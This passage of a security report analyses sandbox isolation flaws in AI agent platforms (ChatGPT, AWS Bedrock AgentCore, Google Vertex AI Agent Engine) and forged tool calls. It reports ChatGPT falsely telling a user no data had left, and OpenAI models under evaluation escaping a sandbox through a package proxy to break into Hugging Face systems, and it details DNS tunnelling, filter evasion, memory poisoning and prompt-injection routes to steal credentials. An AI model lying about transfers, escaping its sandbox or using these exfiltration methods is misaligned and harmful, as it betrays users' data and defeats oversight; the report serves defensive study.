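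Check Point demonstrated the attack with a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user described some symptoms, uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name, and asked for an interpretation. The GPT gave one, and meanwhile the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not and that the file was only in a secure internal location.

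When a custom GPT sends data to an outside service through the legitimate route, ChatGPT shows the user where the data will go and asks for approval. Sending data through DNS did not trigger this request. Check Point says the model did not recognize the lookups as a transfer because it assumed its code environment could not send anything out. This explanation fits the false answer in the demonstration, but Check Point did not test it separately. If it is right, a statement about the sandbox that was meant to describe a safeguard made the model less likely to recognize a transfer.

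The researchers also used the tunnel to run commands in the container from outside. The results went to their server without appearing in the conversation, so they bypassed the checks that ChatGPT applies to its answers.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem itself. It finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before Check Point published. The Hacker News (2026) reports that there is no evidence of malicious use. (Researchers found a DNS channel in the code interpreters of Amazon's AgentCore as well, as Sonrai Security's *Global S3* mentions.)

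| | DNS channel | Package repository channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the data arrived | A server on the internet | Another ChatGPT account |
| What the attacker needed besides a planted instruction | A domain and the server that answers for it | A second ChatGPT account |
| What Check Point extracted | Details from an uploaded file and the model's conclusions | Data from a connected Gmail account |
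| What the victim could see | No warning or request for approval | A label after ChatGPT had read the mail |
| How OpenAI closed it | A fix it had fully deployed by 20 February 2026 | Taking the Artifactory instance out of service |

Only the repository channel passed data between tenants through shared storage. The DNS channel was an ordinary leak to the outside and would have worked even if ChatGPT had had a single user. The repository channel may also be harder to notice, because requests to an internal package service stay inside the network, where an operator expects to see many of them. DNS tunnelling sends lookups of long, unfamiliar names out of the operator's network, and security teams know to watch for these.

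The difference in what Check Point extracted is weak evidence about the channels, because either could have carried either kind of data. The difference probably does explain the label, because ChatGPT's interface displays calls to connected apps. Reading Gmail requires such a call, while the doctor GPT already had the file and the symptoms in its conversation.

Willison's tests show that the package proxies were already in use in January, before the DNS fix was complete. An operator that closes one route out of a sandbox must separately check every other service the sandbox can reach, including services that never forward anything to the internet. Package services also need checking because, in a July 2026 incident involving different flaws, OpenAI models under evaluation left their sandbox through a package proxy and then broke into systems at Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026).

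### What would have closed the cross-account channel

OpenAI could have kept a package service and still closed the channel by ensuring that no account could write anything another could read. There are several ways to do this, some considerably more demanding than others. All of them would only stop data from leaving through this channel. A planted instruction could still make ChatGPT read the victim's mail, but the attacker would need another way to get it out.

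**Read-only credentials** are the least disruptive repair. A container has to download packages but has no evident need to label them, so OpenAI could have withdrawn the right to change properties without users noticing. In the notation above, $W_a$ becomes empty for every account, at least for properties and files.

The main drawback is that someone has to try every kind of request the product accepts, because a role meant for readers may include a right nobody intended. The operator also depends on the product to enforce the restriction. On 27 July 2026 JFrog published a list of security flaws in Artifactory, including one that could give a logged-in user temporary administrator access to the platform. Another let users with permission to read builds see environment properties belonging to a different repository. On an unpatched server, a read-only credential may allow more than reading,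 so the operator has to install updates quickly. The operator can also put a gateway in front of the server that passes only download requests, but the gateway is one more component to maintain. A later section examines this kind of proxy.

A small gap remains if the repository fetches packages on demand. The first download of an obscure package also writes it to the cache, and another account might be able to tell from a faster response that somebody has already requested it. That would be a slow and unreliable way to send a message, and Check Point's attack did not use it.

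The repository could give each account a separate view, with the same packages for everyone but a private area for anything the account writes. No two accounts would then share a writable location. DeepSeek's DSec does something similar with its file systems.

This option makes sense if tenants have a good reason to write, such as storing their own private packages. It is a lot of work for a service with as many accounts as ChatGPT, because the operator has to issue a different credential to each account's containers, keep track of all the private areas and delete them when they are no longer needed. If the operator also gives every account a separate cache, it loses much of the speed that the common cache was meant to provide. The isolation also depends on the repository matching every request to the right tenant, and Asana's exposure showed that software can return the wrong organisation's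 data even without an attack.

The operator must also decide what counts as a tenant. If the private area belongs to the account, an instruction planted in one conversation could cause data to be left there for the same user's later conversations. An area tied to a single container and deleted with it would prevent that, but the private packages that justified the design would be deleted too.

The operator could disable properties, the writable metadata on packages, either for requests from containers or altogether. This would barely affect the containers. It would affect the operator's own staff more if they use properties to mark which packages have passed a security scan, since they would then need another way to mark them or a second repository.

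This would have stopped Check Point's method, but it is the weakest of the fixes because it covers only one kind of writable data. If a container can still upload a file, or change any other value that the repository later displays, the attacker can use that instead. An operator relying on this fix has to list every such value and review the list whenever the product changes. It makes more sense alongside read-only credentials than in place of them.

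The operator could use a **static mirror**, a plain file server from which containers download a fixed selection of packages. Such a server needs no properties or user roles, and it cannot fetch missing packages from the internet. Downloads do not change what is stored, so a static mirror also removes the gap in the on-demand cache. Containers could still affect one another's response times by keeping the server busy, as they could on almost any shared machine.

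This approach is less convenient. Someone has to choose the packages, store them and update the copy. Between updates, users do not get new versions, including security fixes. If a package is missing, the installation fails, and the agent has to find another way to do the task. This would happen fairly often with a small selection, because agents choose packages as they work. A larger selection reduces the failures but requires more storage and vetting.

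For a consumer service like ChatGPT, read-only credentials behind a gateway that passes only downloads seem like the best tradeoff, since they close the demonstrated channel and keep all packages available. A static mirror suits sandboxes that handle especially sensitive data and run programs whose package needs the operator can predict.

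## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: credentials within reach of executed code

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is the platform on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts its customers' agents. Its sandboxes can hold credentials for the cloud account of the company that built the agent, whereas the credentials in ChatGPT's containers gave access to a package server. Researchers at four companies have shown how someone who can run code in a sandbox can take those cloud account credentials and use them.

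Sonrai Security, BeyondTrust, Palo Alto Networks and Mitigant all sell security products, and some of their articles advertise those products. This may explain a name like "Agent God Mode", but it is little reason to doubt their findings, because AWS confirmed several of them and describes much of the same behaviour in its own documentation. AWS and the companies disagree mostly about whether the behaviour is a defect.

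### One way of supplying credentials to four services

BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* (2026) describes four AgentCore services with a common design. Runtime runs an agent program that the customer supplies. Harness, which is built on Runtime, provides a ready-made agent loop, so the customer only has to choose such things as the model and tools. Code Interpreter runs programs and shell commands, and Browser gives agents a web browser to operate.

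Each of these runs in a Firecracker microVM. The customer can attach an execution role when creating the service, and Runtime and Harness require one. AgentCore obtains temporary credentials for the role and supplies them through a metadata service inside the microVM. The agent uses them for tasks such as calling a model or reading a file from S3, Amazon's storage service.

AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that in every network mode, "any code or actor running inside the VM" can obtain the credentials.

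Stronger separation between microVMs would not change this, because the credentials are on the same side of the boundary as the code. An attacker can also copy them and use them from another computer. The boundary does keep the code away from credentials in other microVMs. How much an attacker gains therefore depends on what this one role permits. (A later section explains how Firecracker isolates its machines.)

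In August 2026 AWS added Instances, another way to run agents, with less of that separation. Several agents in the same session can share a virtual server in the customer's account. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* states that any code on the server can read the credentials of every agent there, and that agents should share a server only if they trust each other.

### Using an interpreter means using its role

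Code Interpreter exists separately from any agent, although AWS presents it as a tool for agents. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* pointed out in 2025 that a person or program with the right permissions in the account can open a session and submit code directly. AWS's default interpreter has no credentials, but a customer can create a custom interpreter with a role. Anyone who can submit code to that interpreter can then do whatever the role permits.

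This bypasses one of AWS's usual controls, the trust policy, which lists who may act under a role. An AgentCore role's trust policy must list the AgentCore service, but it need not list the people who submit code. They use the role through AgentCore, which is a deputy in Hardy's sense.

Sonrai Security wanted to attach a resource policy to each interpreter to control who could use it, but AgentCore did not support these policies at the time. AWS has since added them for some services. AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists Runtime, Memory (which stores what agents remember) and Gateway (through which agents reach tools), but not Code Interpreter. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, customers have also been able to restrict access to AgentCore resources across a whole organisation since November 2026. These organisation-wide restrictions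 help, but a developer who creates an interpreter usually cannot set them.

Code Interpreter's Sandbox network mode blocks connections to the internet and to most AWS services, but Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* showed that code running in this mode can still use the interpreter's role, so a powerful role remains a risk. The code could read from S3 through S3's ordinary interface, which requires credentials, so the credentials had to be somewhere in the microVM.

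An AWS filter rejected submitted code that contained either of two strings typical of requests to the metadata service, but code that assembled the strings from smaller parts got through. The interpreter returned the credentials as ordinary output, and the researchers used them from their own computer to call services that the sandbox could not reach.

AWS replied that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for giving interpreters suitable roles. It also published the page with the warning quoted above.

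### A command line beside the agent

In March 2026 AWS introduced InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand, a call that runs a shell command in an agent's microVM. It is meant for jobs that do not need a model, such as running tests or building software. According to BeyondTrust, the command runs as root, whereas the agent runs as an ordinary user. The command bypasses the agent program and the model, so guardrails there (checks on what the model reads, writes or does) do not affect it. The command can collect the role's credentials and return them to the caller.

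BeyondTrust says this takes a single permission. The caller also needs the target's identifier, which anyone allowed to list the account's agents can look up. For Harness, AWS's *Security and access controls* lists a second required permission, to invoke the agent, which legitimate users may already have. Runtimes that authenticate callers with web tokens instead of AWS identities reject the attack as BeyondTrust describes it.

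People can hold the permission without knowing it, because AWS's full-access policy and any policy that allows all AgentCore actions include it. A company that wrote such a policy in 2025 therefore gave its holders a root command line in March 2026 without editing the policy. Hardy's compiler also went wrong because of an authority added later. AWS recommends withholding the permission from anyone who does not need to run commands directly.

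An attacker who can create AgentCore resources can also attach a more powerful role to a new one. This requires several permissions, including PassRole, which allows handing a role to a service, but the attacker can choose any role that PassRole covers and AgentCore can use. BeyondTrust thinks most accidental escalation paths come from granting PassRole too broadly.

(Harness also had an unrelated flaw, CVE-2026-18830, which belongs with tool calls that no model has made, the subject of a later section.)

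### Metadata requests without a token

Runtime is not designed to run untrusted code, but the agent in it may still be vulnerable to server-side request forgery. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, found that AgentCore's metadata service answered simple requests without requiring a session token, so an outsider could have used request forgery to read the role's credentials.

The newer version of the metadata service requires two steps. A program first requests a token, using a different type of request from the one that fetches a web page, and then sends the token in a header when it requests credentials. This stops many request forgery attacks, because the attacker often controls only the address of the request.

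Unit 42 reported the problem in November 2025. Since 14 February 2026, all newly deployed agents have accepted only requests with a token. Customers have to turn on this requirement for older agents, using a single setting documented in AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration*. When AWS made the change, interpreters and browsers also began to support tokens, but they still accepted requests without one by default.

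Unit 42 did not consider the missing token a vulnerability in Code Interpreter, because code running there can carry out both steps anyway. BeyondTrust later showed that tokens do not protect Browser either. The program that controls the browser runs outside the microVM and can rewrite the browser's requests, including their type and headers, before they leave.

### Default roles that cover the whole account

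AWS offered a starter toolkit that set up everything an agent needed, including its execution role. Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock* (2026) reports that this role applied to every AgentCore agent in the account and not only to the new one. An agent with the default role could

- read and write any agent's memory,
- run code in any interpreter, each of which may have a role of its own,
- download any container image in the account, including images unrelated to agents, and
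- send requests to any other agent.

An attacker could open another agent's memory only with the memory's identifier, which is hard to guess. But Unit 42 used the permission to download images to get another agent's image, and found the identifier in a file inside it. With it, an attacker could read that agent's conversations with its users or plant false entries for the agent to rely on later.

Unit 42 assumes the attacker has already compromised an agent, which a prompt injection does not always achieve. A model that follows a planted instruction can still act only through the tools its runtime provides, and few runtimes provide one for downloading container images. The attacker would need to run code in the agent's microVM or steal its credentials. This is easier on Harness, which gives the model a shell tool.

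In *AgentCore or AgentSore*, Torkura (2026) reproduced the attack for Mitigant and extended it to all four permissions. He set up two agents in one account and gave the attacking agent the default role. The test took about four minutes including setup, and the attack itself took less than a minute. One request returned the victim's conversation history, which contained access keys and customer support messages. He also planted an instruction in the victim's memory. AgentCore turned it into a long-term memory record, so it would have influenced later sessions too.

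The test confirms that the permissions work as Unit 42 described. It cannot show how many companies are exposed, because Torkura built both agents for the test. The interpreter route helps an attacker only if another interpreter in the account has a more powerful role.

AWS told Unit 42 that roles from the toolkit "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. According to Torkura, AWS now advises customers to replace the toolkit with a newer command-line tool. Neither the warning nor the advice changes the roles of agents that customers have already deployed.

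### The DNS route out of Sandbox mode

Sonrai Security had submitted the code itself, so it received the stolen credentials as output. An attacker who has only planted text needs another way to extract them. BeyondTrust and Unit 42 separately found that code in Sandbox mode could still look up public domain names, which made DNS tunnelling possible, as in ChatGPT's containers. AWS had described the mode as "complete isolation with no external access".

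In BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), the attack starts with a spreadsheet that contains instructions for the model. If a chatbot includes the spreadsheet's text in its prompt, the model may write the attacker's program into the code it sends to the interpreter. The program receives commands through the IP addresses in DNS answers. Three of the four numbers in each address stand for characters. The program returns results in pieces of at most 60 characters. The researchers used this channel to list the S3 storage the interpreter's role could read, and extracted sample customer records and keys.

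Unit 42 found an address for uploading logs to S3 in the metadata service. The microVM could use that address only if it could look up domain names, so Unit 42 tested an unrelated public domain, and the lookup succeeded. Unit 42 also notes that customers who trust the promised isolation may give a sandboxed interpreter a more powerful role than they would give one with internet access.

BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but had withdrawn it by 17 November, and on 23 December it said that it would change the documentation instead. In the revised text, AWS promised "limited external network access". AWS said in a public statement that Sandbox mode allowed DNS lookups because S3 needs them, and The Hacker News reported in March 2026 that AWS considered the behaviour intended functionality. On 15 April, a month after BeyondTrust published,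 AWS blocked the tunnelling after all, though BeyondTrust does not explain how.

For complete isolation, AWS recommends VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to a virtual private cloud (VPC) that the customer controls. The customer can then block DNS lookups for unknown domains, but has to configure the network and its connections to AWS services. VPC mode does not remove the credentials from the microVM, so people allowed to submit code can still read them in the output.

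### What AWS considers the customer's job

AWS can reasonably argue that the credential design is intended. A program that reads files from S3 has to authenticate, and Amazon's ordinary virtual servers have supplied credentials through a metadata service for years. BeyondTrust concedes that an attacker who steals a role's credentials can do only what the role permits.

On the other hand, supplying credentials to every program in the machine is a riskier default for a code interpreter than for an ordinary server. A company usually knows what programs it has installed on its servers, but an interpreter runs code that nobody has reviewed, possibly in response to instructions in a stranger's document.

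AWS's advice is that a role should have no more privileges than the users who can invoke it. Let $P(r)$ be the set of actions that role $r$ permits, and let $C$ be the set of users who can run code under it. Nobody gains authority by doing so if

$$P(r) \subseteq P(c) \quad \text{for every } c \in C.$$

A company can apply this rule to its developers, who have their own AWS permissions. It is much harder to apply to customers who use an assistant. The bakery's employees have no permissions in the accounting company's AWS account, so $P(c)$ is empty for them, and only a role that permits nothing would satisfy the rule. But the assistant is useful because it can read invoices that they cannot fetch from AWS themselves. The company therefore has to either prevent such users from running their own code under the role or make sure the role gives access only to data they are allowed to see.

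### Three customers, three agents, one account

Suppose the accounting company gives the bakery, the florist and a garage an agent each, all in one AWS account. Each agent has its own container image, memory and interpreter. Each interpreter's role can read only that customer's invoice folder, and the agents' own roles give no direct access to invoices. An attacker gains control of the bakery's agent, perhaps through a flaw in a software package it uses.

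The permissions that Unit 42 describes in the default role let the attacker download the florist's and the garage's images. If the images contain memory identifiers, the attacker can read and alter both memories. The agent can also run code in all three interpreters, so the attacker can read all three invoice folders.

The invoices are easy to miss in a review of the agent's permissions. Let $D(r)$ be the data that role $r$ can read directly, and $X(r)$ the set of roles on interpreters in which it can run code. The data within reach is then

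$$R(r) = D(r) \cup \bigcup_{s \in X(r)} R(s).$$

For the bakery's agent, $D(r)$ contains no invoices at all, while $R(r)$ contains everyone's. (BeyondTrust describes the default role as broader still, with read access to all S3 storage in the account. With that version the attacker would not even need the interpreters.)

A scoped role grants access only to the bakery's own image, memory and interpreter. The attacker still gets the bakery's conversations and invoices, but not the florist's or the garage's. If the company used one interpreter for all three agents, with a role that can read every folder, the bakery's agent could again reach all the invoices despite its scoped role.

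Removing the interpreter's role protects against an attacker who can run code there but does not control the agent. That attacker finds no credentials and can read only the files in the session. However, the agent now has to fetch the invoices and pass them to the interpreter, so the agent's role must allow access to the bakery's folder. An attacker who controls the agent can therefore read as much as before. If the company removes the interpreter's role but leaves the default role on the agents, the other customers' memories also remain exposed.

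If each customer has its own AWS account, even the default role can reach only the bakery's resources. Access from one AWS account to another requires permission on both sides, and the florist's account grants none. Everything in the bakery's account is still exposed, including any other agents the company runs there for the bakery.

| Arrangement | Attacker controls the bakery's agent | Attacker only runs code in the bakery's interpreter |
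| --- | --- | --- |
| Default role on the agents | Memories, images and invoices of all three customers | The bakery's invoices |
| Scoped roles | The bakery's memory, image and invoices | The bakery's invoices |
| Scoped roles, no role on the interpreter | The bakery's memory, image and invoices | Files in the current session |
| An account per customer, default role | Everything in the bakery's account | The bakery's invoices |

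The second column assumes that the company wrote a narrow role for each interpreter. BeyondTrust found open-source examples that also attached the toolkit's default role to interpreters. In those cases, stealing credentials from the interpreter is as bad as taking over the agent.

Separate accounts best limit the damage from a mistake, because an error in one policy can expose only one customer. However, the company has to maintain every role, log and deployment separately for each customer, which is manageable for three customers but a lot of work for thousands. Scoped roles with no role on the interpreters are less work to maintain and protect the other customers equally well, as long as the policies contain no mistakes. A company with a few customers and very sensitive data should probably use both.

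### When customers share one agent

Many companies will not run a separate agent for each customer. If the bakery and the florist use the same agent, their sessions run in different microVMs but still share one role, and so have the same access.

AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* describes a software provider whose two clients call one shared Runtime from their own AWS accounts. The policies control which client identities may call the agent and, for one client, from which network, but they do not limit what the shared execution role can read once a call arrives.

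One user can also gain access to another user's session. The caller of an agent supplies a session identifier, and AWS checks its format but not whether it belongs to that caller. Suppose the accounting company's server makes all its calls under one identity and accepts whatever session identifier a user's browser sends. A florist's employee who obtained the identifier of the bakery's session could then continue that session. AWS tells its customers to keep their own record of which session belongs to which user or, for high-security uses, to call the agent under a separate identity for each user or group.

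In October 2026 AWS added session context keys, which let a single role policy restrict each session to its own data. The keys address the problem directly, but are available only on the newer version of Runtime. The company must still connect each session to the right customer.

### Calls that leave no record by default

CloudTrail, AWS's log of calls to its services, records the creation of AgentCore resources by default, but not most of the calls that an attacker would use afterwards. Customers can pay to have these calls recorded as "data events", which show who called what and when, but not the submitted command or code.

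| Action | CloudTrail by default | Where the content appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creating an agent, interpreter or browser | Recorded | In the CloudTrail entry |
| Running a command beside an agent | Not recorded | A separate log that AWS creates automatically |
| Running code in an interpreter | Not recorded | A separate log, if the customer sets one up |
| Controlling a browser | Not recorded | Nowhere |
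| Reading or writing an agent's memory | Not recorded | Hidden, even with data events on |

In Torkura's test, the data events showed that one agent had written to the other's memory, but AWS had redacted the planted instruction. The image download did appear in the default log, but as a request that could easily have been legitimate.

The interpreter's log stores the code's output as well as the code, so after a theft it contains the stolen credentials. Anyone who can read the log before the credentials expire can use them too.

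When an attacker uses stolen credentials elsewhere, CloudTrail attributes the calls to the interpreter's role. Sonrai Security notes that these calls may blend in with the interpreter's normal work, such as reading files from S3. To find out who took the credentials, an investigator would need the record of who ran code in the interpreter, which exists only if the customer had already turned on data events.

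## Google Vertex AI Agent Engine: the platform's own service account

On AgentCore, the execution role belongs to the customer, even if a toolkit wrote it. Google's counterpart, Vertex AI Agent Engine, runs agents under an account that Google itself creates and manages, unless the customer chooses another. In 2026, two security companies showed what someone who controls an agent's code can do with that account. (Google now calls the product Agent Runtime, part of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. An older name, Reasoning Engine, survives in the names of accounts and permissions.)

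### Three projects and one account

Google Cloud groups resources and permissions into projects, which are roughly comparable to AWS accounts. An agent on Agent Engine involves three of them. The customer keeps its files and data in its own project. The agent runs in a tenant project, which Google manages and, according to Unit 42's *Double Agents*, uses only for that deployment. Google operates the service and supplies container images from a producer project.

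The agent therefore runs on Google's side but needs files, sessions and memories from the customer's side. Google connects the two with a service agent, which is a service account (not an AI agent) that a Google service uses to act in a customer's project. Agent Engine has one service agent per project, so all AI agents in a project that use the default share an identity.

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* explains that a running resource has its own identity, separate from its creator's. Only the resource's identity determines what it can reach. This is practical because an agent has to keep working when its developer is away. It also makes the service agent a deputy in Hardy's sense, since anyone who can change the agent's code can use permissions they were never given.

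If the accounting company had put the bakery's, the florist's and the garage's agents in one Google project, all three would by default run under the same service agent, which can read every storage bucket (a top-level container for files) in the project. An attacker who took over the bakery's agent could then read the florist's invoices without going through other agents' interpreters, as was necessary on AgentCore.

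### What Unit 42 reached with the account's credentials

According to The Hacker News' *Vertex AI Vulnerability Exposes Google Cloud Data and Private Artifacts* (2026), Unit 42 published its study on 31 March 2026. The researchers used Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) to build a test agent with a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service. After deployment, any call to the agent returned the service agent's access token in its answer.

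With the token, Unit 42's researchers could list and read everything in the customer project's storage buckets. They could also use it to access some of Google's private image repositories, whose names had appeared in the deployment's logs. Ordinary customer accounts couldn't access these repositories, but the service agent could. The researchers downloaded the images at the core of Agent Engine and found other restricted images by listing the repositories' contents.

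The researchers found that the tenant project's storage contained the files Google had used to build their agent. One file contained the names of internal Google projects and buckets. The researchers tried to open one of the buckets, but Google's access controls blocked them.

| Target on Google's side | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Private image repositories | Researchers listed the contents and downloaded images |
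| Storage in the tenant project | Researchers listed the buckets and read their own agent's deployment files |
| An internal bucket named in those files | Access refused |
| Changing production images | Google says its controls prevent this |

Unit 42 does not report reaching any other customer's data. This is partly because the tenant project served only the researchers' own agent, and the images they describe contained Google's software. The leak exposed proprietary code, along with information that could help someone find further flaws.

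Write access to the images would have been much worse. Many customers' agents presumably start from the same images, so an attacker who replaced one could have run code in other companies' agents, as at Hugging Face. When Unit 42 asked, Google said that the service agent cannot alter production images, but Unit 42 does not describe testing this itself.

The token's scopes, which limit the Google services it can be used with, were also very broad, covering Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers could not narrow them. But access requires both a scope and a matching permission, and the service agent has no permissions for these services by default. If a company later granted those permissions, the scopes would not block access.

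AWS's rule is that a role should have no more privileges than its users. Customers could not apply this rule to Google's default service account as Unit 42 found it, because the account could read image repositories that ordinary customer accounts cannot. Even a project's owner therefore gained privileges by running code in an agent.

The study is weaker evidence about how an outsider would gain this access, because the researchers wrote the malicious tool themselves. Unit 42 suggests that an attacker could publish a helpful-looking agent for companies to deploy. That seems plausible because developers readily reuse shared code. An attacker who can only plant text for the agent to read would have a harder time, as on AgentCore.

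A different flaw in Vertex AI, which did not involve the service agent, did let one Google customer attack another. When a customer uploaded a model without choosing a storage bucket, Google's SDK derived a bucket name from the project's ID and region. Unit 42 found that an attacker could create a bucket with that name first, in the attacker's own project. The SDK then uploaded the victim's model there, and the attacker had a short time to replace it with a malicious one. According to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026), Google fixed this in SDK version 1.148.0, and Unit 42 saw no exploitation.

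### Editing an agent is enough

Unit 42 deployed its own agent. In January, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber had shown in *Double Agent* that someone with permission only to update an existing agent can gain access to the same account.

When a developer deploys or updates an agent with the ADK, their computer packages the Python code and uploads it to a storage bucket, and Agent Engine loads it from there. A tool can contain any Python code. Shparaga and Hasson hid a reverse shell, a program that connects to an attacker's computer and takes commands from it, in an ordinary currency conversion tool. The shell started the next time someone used the tool, and that person could have been a legitimate user. The researchers could then request the service agent's token from the metadata service.

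This required the reasoningEngines.update permission. Agent Engine accepted code from a public bucket in any account, so the attacker didn't need write access to a bucket in the victim's project.

According to Shparaga and Hasson, an attacker gains access to all chat sessions, all of the agents' memories, and the storage buckets. Google's list of the role's permissions also includes creating, changing and deleting memories, so an attacker could plant false ones, as Torkura did on AgentCore. If the accounting company hired a contractor to maintain its agents, the contractor could read every customer's invoices even without being given access to storage.

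Their second finding concerns Ray on Vertex AI, a service for spreading large computations over many machines. A Ray cluster's head node coordinates the other machines, and Google attached another service agent, the Custom Code Service Agent, to it. A user with the read-only role Vertex AI Viewer could open the cluster's page in Google's web console and click a link to a command line on the head node. The command line ran as root, so the user could fetch the service agent's token.

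The account's role includes permission to issue tokens for other service accounts, but that token's scopes blocked this in the researchers' tests. The token still allowed reading and writing in storage buckets, logs and BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large datasets, so a role meant for viewing could be used to make changes.

Google replied that both services were "working as intended", though it forwarded the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. This position is reasonable for Agent Engine, because someone allowed to replace a program's code can usually do whatever the program can do. Google Cloud also now states that permission to create an agent implies read access to the project's stored files, but an administrator who has not read that note is unlikely to guess this from the permission's name.

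The reply is much harder to accept for Ray, because customers who grant a viewer role don't expect it to give the holder a root command line and write access to the company's data. Shparaga and Hasson advise customers to restrict both permissions themselves.

### The same design in 2024

Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024, described an earlier attack using the Custom Code Service Agent. The researchers needed only permission to create custom training jobs, which run a customer's code in a tenant project. Their job ran under this account, which let them read and write all storage buckets in the customer's project and read all BigQuery tables. They also downloaded restricted images from Google's internal repositories. *Double Agents* reported something similar for Agent Engine more than a year later.

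In a second attack, they deployed a poisoned model like one a data scientist might download from a public library. Its code ran under a read-only account in the tenant project, which had enough access to copy every other model deployed from the same customer project. This included adapters, the extra weights produced by fine-tuning, which can reveal something about a company's training data. The stolen models belonged to other teams in the same project, so this attack did not cross between Google's customers either.

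Unit 42 says Google fixed both problems. However, Google's documentation still warns that permission to create custom jobs "effectively grants editor-level access" to services such as storage and BigQuery, so a job's code still seems to run under a powerful account.

### The present default

After *Double Agents*, Google changed the ADK's deployment process, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. It also revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses, and recommended that customers supply their own service account, but these changes left the default account as it was.

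Google Cloud's current setup guide, *Set up the environment*, still says that agents use the service agent by default, although it marks a newer option, agent identity, as recommended. Google Cloud's software reference, *vertexai.genai.types.IdentityType*, last updated on 29 May 2026, gives the same default for developers who specify neither an identity type nor a service account.

The account also still has a broad role. It can read all storage, manage memories, deploy and remove models, and obtain tokens for reading source code repositories that the company has linked to the project. A developer who takes the shortest path through the setup therefore ends up with an agent that can read far more than most agents need.

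### What a customer-supplied account fixes

A company that supplies its own service account decides what the agent can reach. The accounting company could create three accounts and let each read one customer's bucket. Code in the agent would probably also lose access to Google's private repositories, because an ordinary service account from the customer's project could not access them in Unit 42's test.

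The company can also control who uses the account. A developer needs the Service Account User role on that account to deploy an agent under it, much as AWS requires PassRole. The default service agent has no such requirement. Google's guide mentions the role for deploying an agent but not for updating one that already uses the account, so XM Cyber's attack may still work, though it would give the attacker an account with fewer permissions.

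However, code inside the agent can still obtain the account's token, as it could with the service agent. One service account can also serve many agents, so a company that creates only one for convenience brings back the shared identity it wanted to avoid.

The account may also end up with broad access. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for developers, says the account should have a role for reading the project's storage. If an administrator grants that role on the whole project rather than on a single bucket, the agent can again read all of the project's storage. The setup guide says the account likely needs the Agent Platform User role, which it also tells developers to request for themselves. An agent with that role can presumably update other agents, so an attacker who controlled it could take over their accounts too.

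Agent identity addresses more of this problem by giving each agent a separate identity. Its default roles cover logging, calling models, and the agent's own sessions, memories and sandboxes. The agent can't access the company's files until somebody grants it permission. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that each token is bound to a certificate in the agent's runtime environment, so Google's services reject a stolen token used elsewhere. Customers can turn this protection off, but Google strongly discourages it.

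| | Default service agent | Customer's own service account | Agent identity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who shares it | All agents in the project that use the default | Any agents the customer assigns to it | Nobody |
| Company files it can read | All storage buckets in the project | Whatever the customer allows | None until the customer allows it |
| Sessions and memories | All in the project | Depends on the roles granted | The agent's own |
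| Stolen token used elsewhere | Works until it expires | Works until it expires | Rejected by default |

The certificate would have blocked the method in *Double Agents* if the researchers had tried to use the returned token from their own computer. It would not have stopped XM Cyber's reverse shell, because an attacker with a command line inside the runtime can use the token there. Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* also describes VPC Service Controls, which block the agent's access to the public internet. This should keep a reverse shell from connecting to an attacker's computer, but data could still leak through the agent's ordinary answers.

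As on AgentCore, neither option separates customers who use the same agent. For the accounting company, the safest arrangement on Google's platform is one agent per customer, each with its own agent identity and access to a single bucket. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* announces that agent identity is generally available on Agent Runtime, so there is little reason to use the default account for a new agent. Google assigns the identity when an agent is created, so the company would probably have to recreate its existing agents.

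## Tool calls accepted without a model having made them

An attacker can sometimes use an agent's authority without stealing its credentials, by making the runtime carry out a tool call that no model has made. Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented several flaws that allow this at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, under the name CoreBreak. They found the flaws in agent software from AWS, Google and the web hosting company Vercel.

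### A tool call is only data

Normally, a model calls a tool by outputting structured data that contains the tool's name and arguments, and the runtime then runs the tool (The Hacker News, 2026).

Anyone who knows the format can write such a block. The runtime has reason to act on it only if it came from the model, in reply to a context the runtime had assembled. In the notation used earlier, round $k$ of a run has a model call $i_k$ and a tool call $\phi_k$. If $O(i_k)$ is the set of tool calls in the model's reply, the runtime should carry out $\phi_k$ only if

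$$\phi_k \in O(i_k).$$

None of the three companies' products enforced this condition. AWS's and Google's software acted on calls or approvals that merely had the right form, and Vercel's acted on requests from any program that resembled the right one. An attacker could therefore supply their own $\phi_k$, in several cases without calling a model.

With CoreBreak, the attacker picks the tool and its arguments directly. In prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker has to get a model to choose the call, and the model may refuse or fill in different arguments. If the model never runs, the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) and filters on what the model reads or writes have no effect.

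### AWS: a tool call in the caller's message

The AWS flaw was in Harness, AgentCore's ready-made agent loop. Applications use Harness by sending a list of messages to the InvokeHarness interface. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), if the last message contained a tool call, the loop could run the named tool without calling the model. The caller had to be authenticated. The flaw scores 8.6 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale for software vulnerabilities.

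If a harness had the shell tool enabled, a caller could presumably have named the tool in a message to run commands and read the execution role's credentials, without the separate permission that AWS requires for direct commands.

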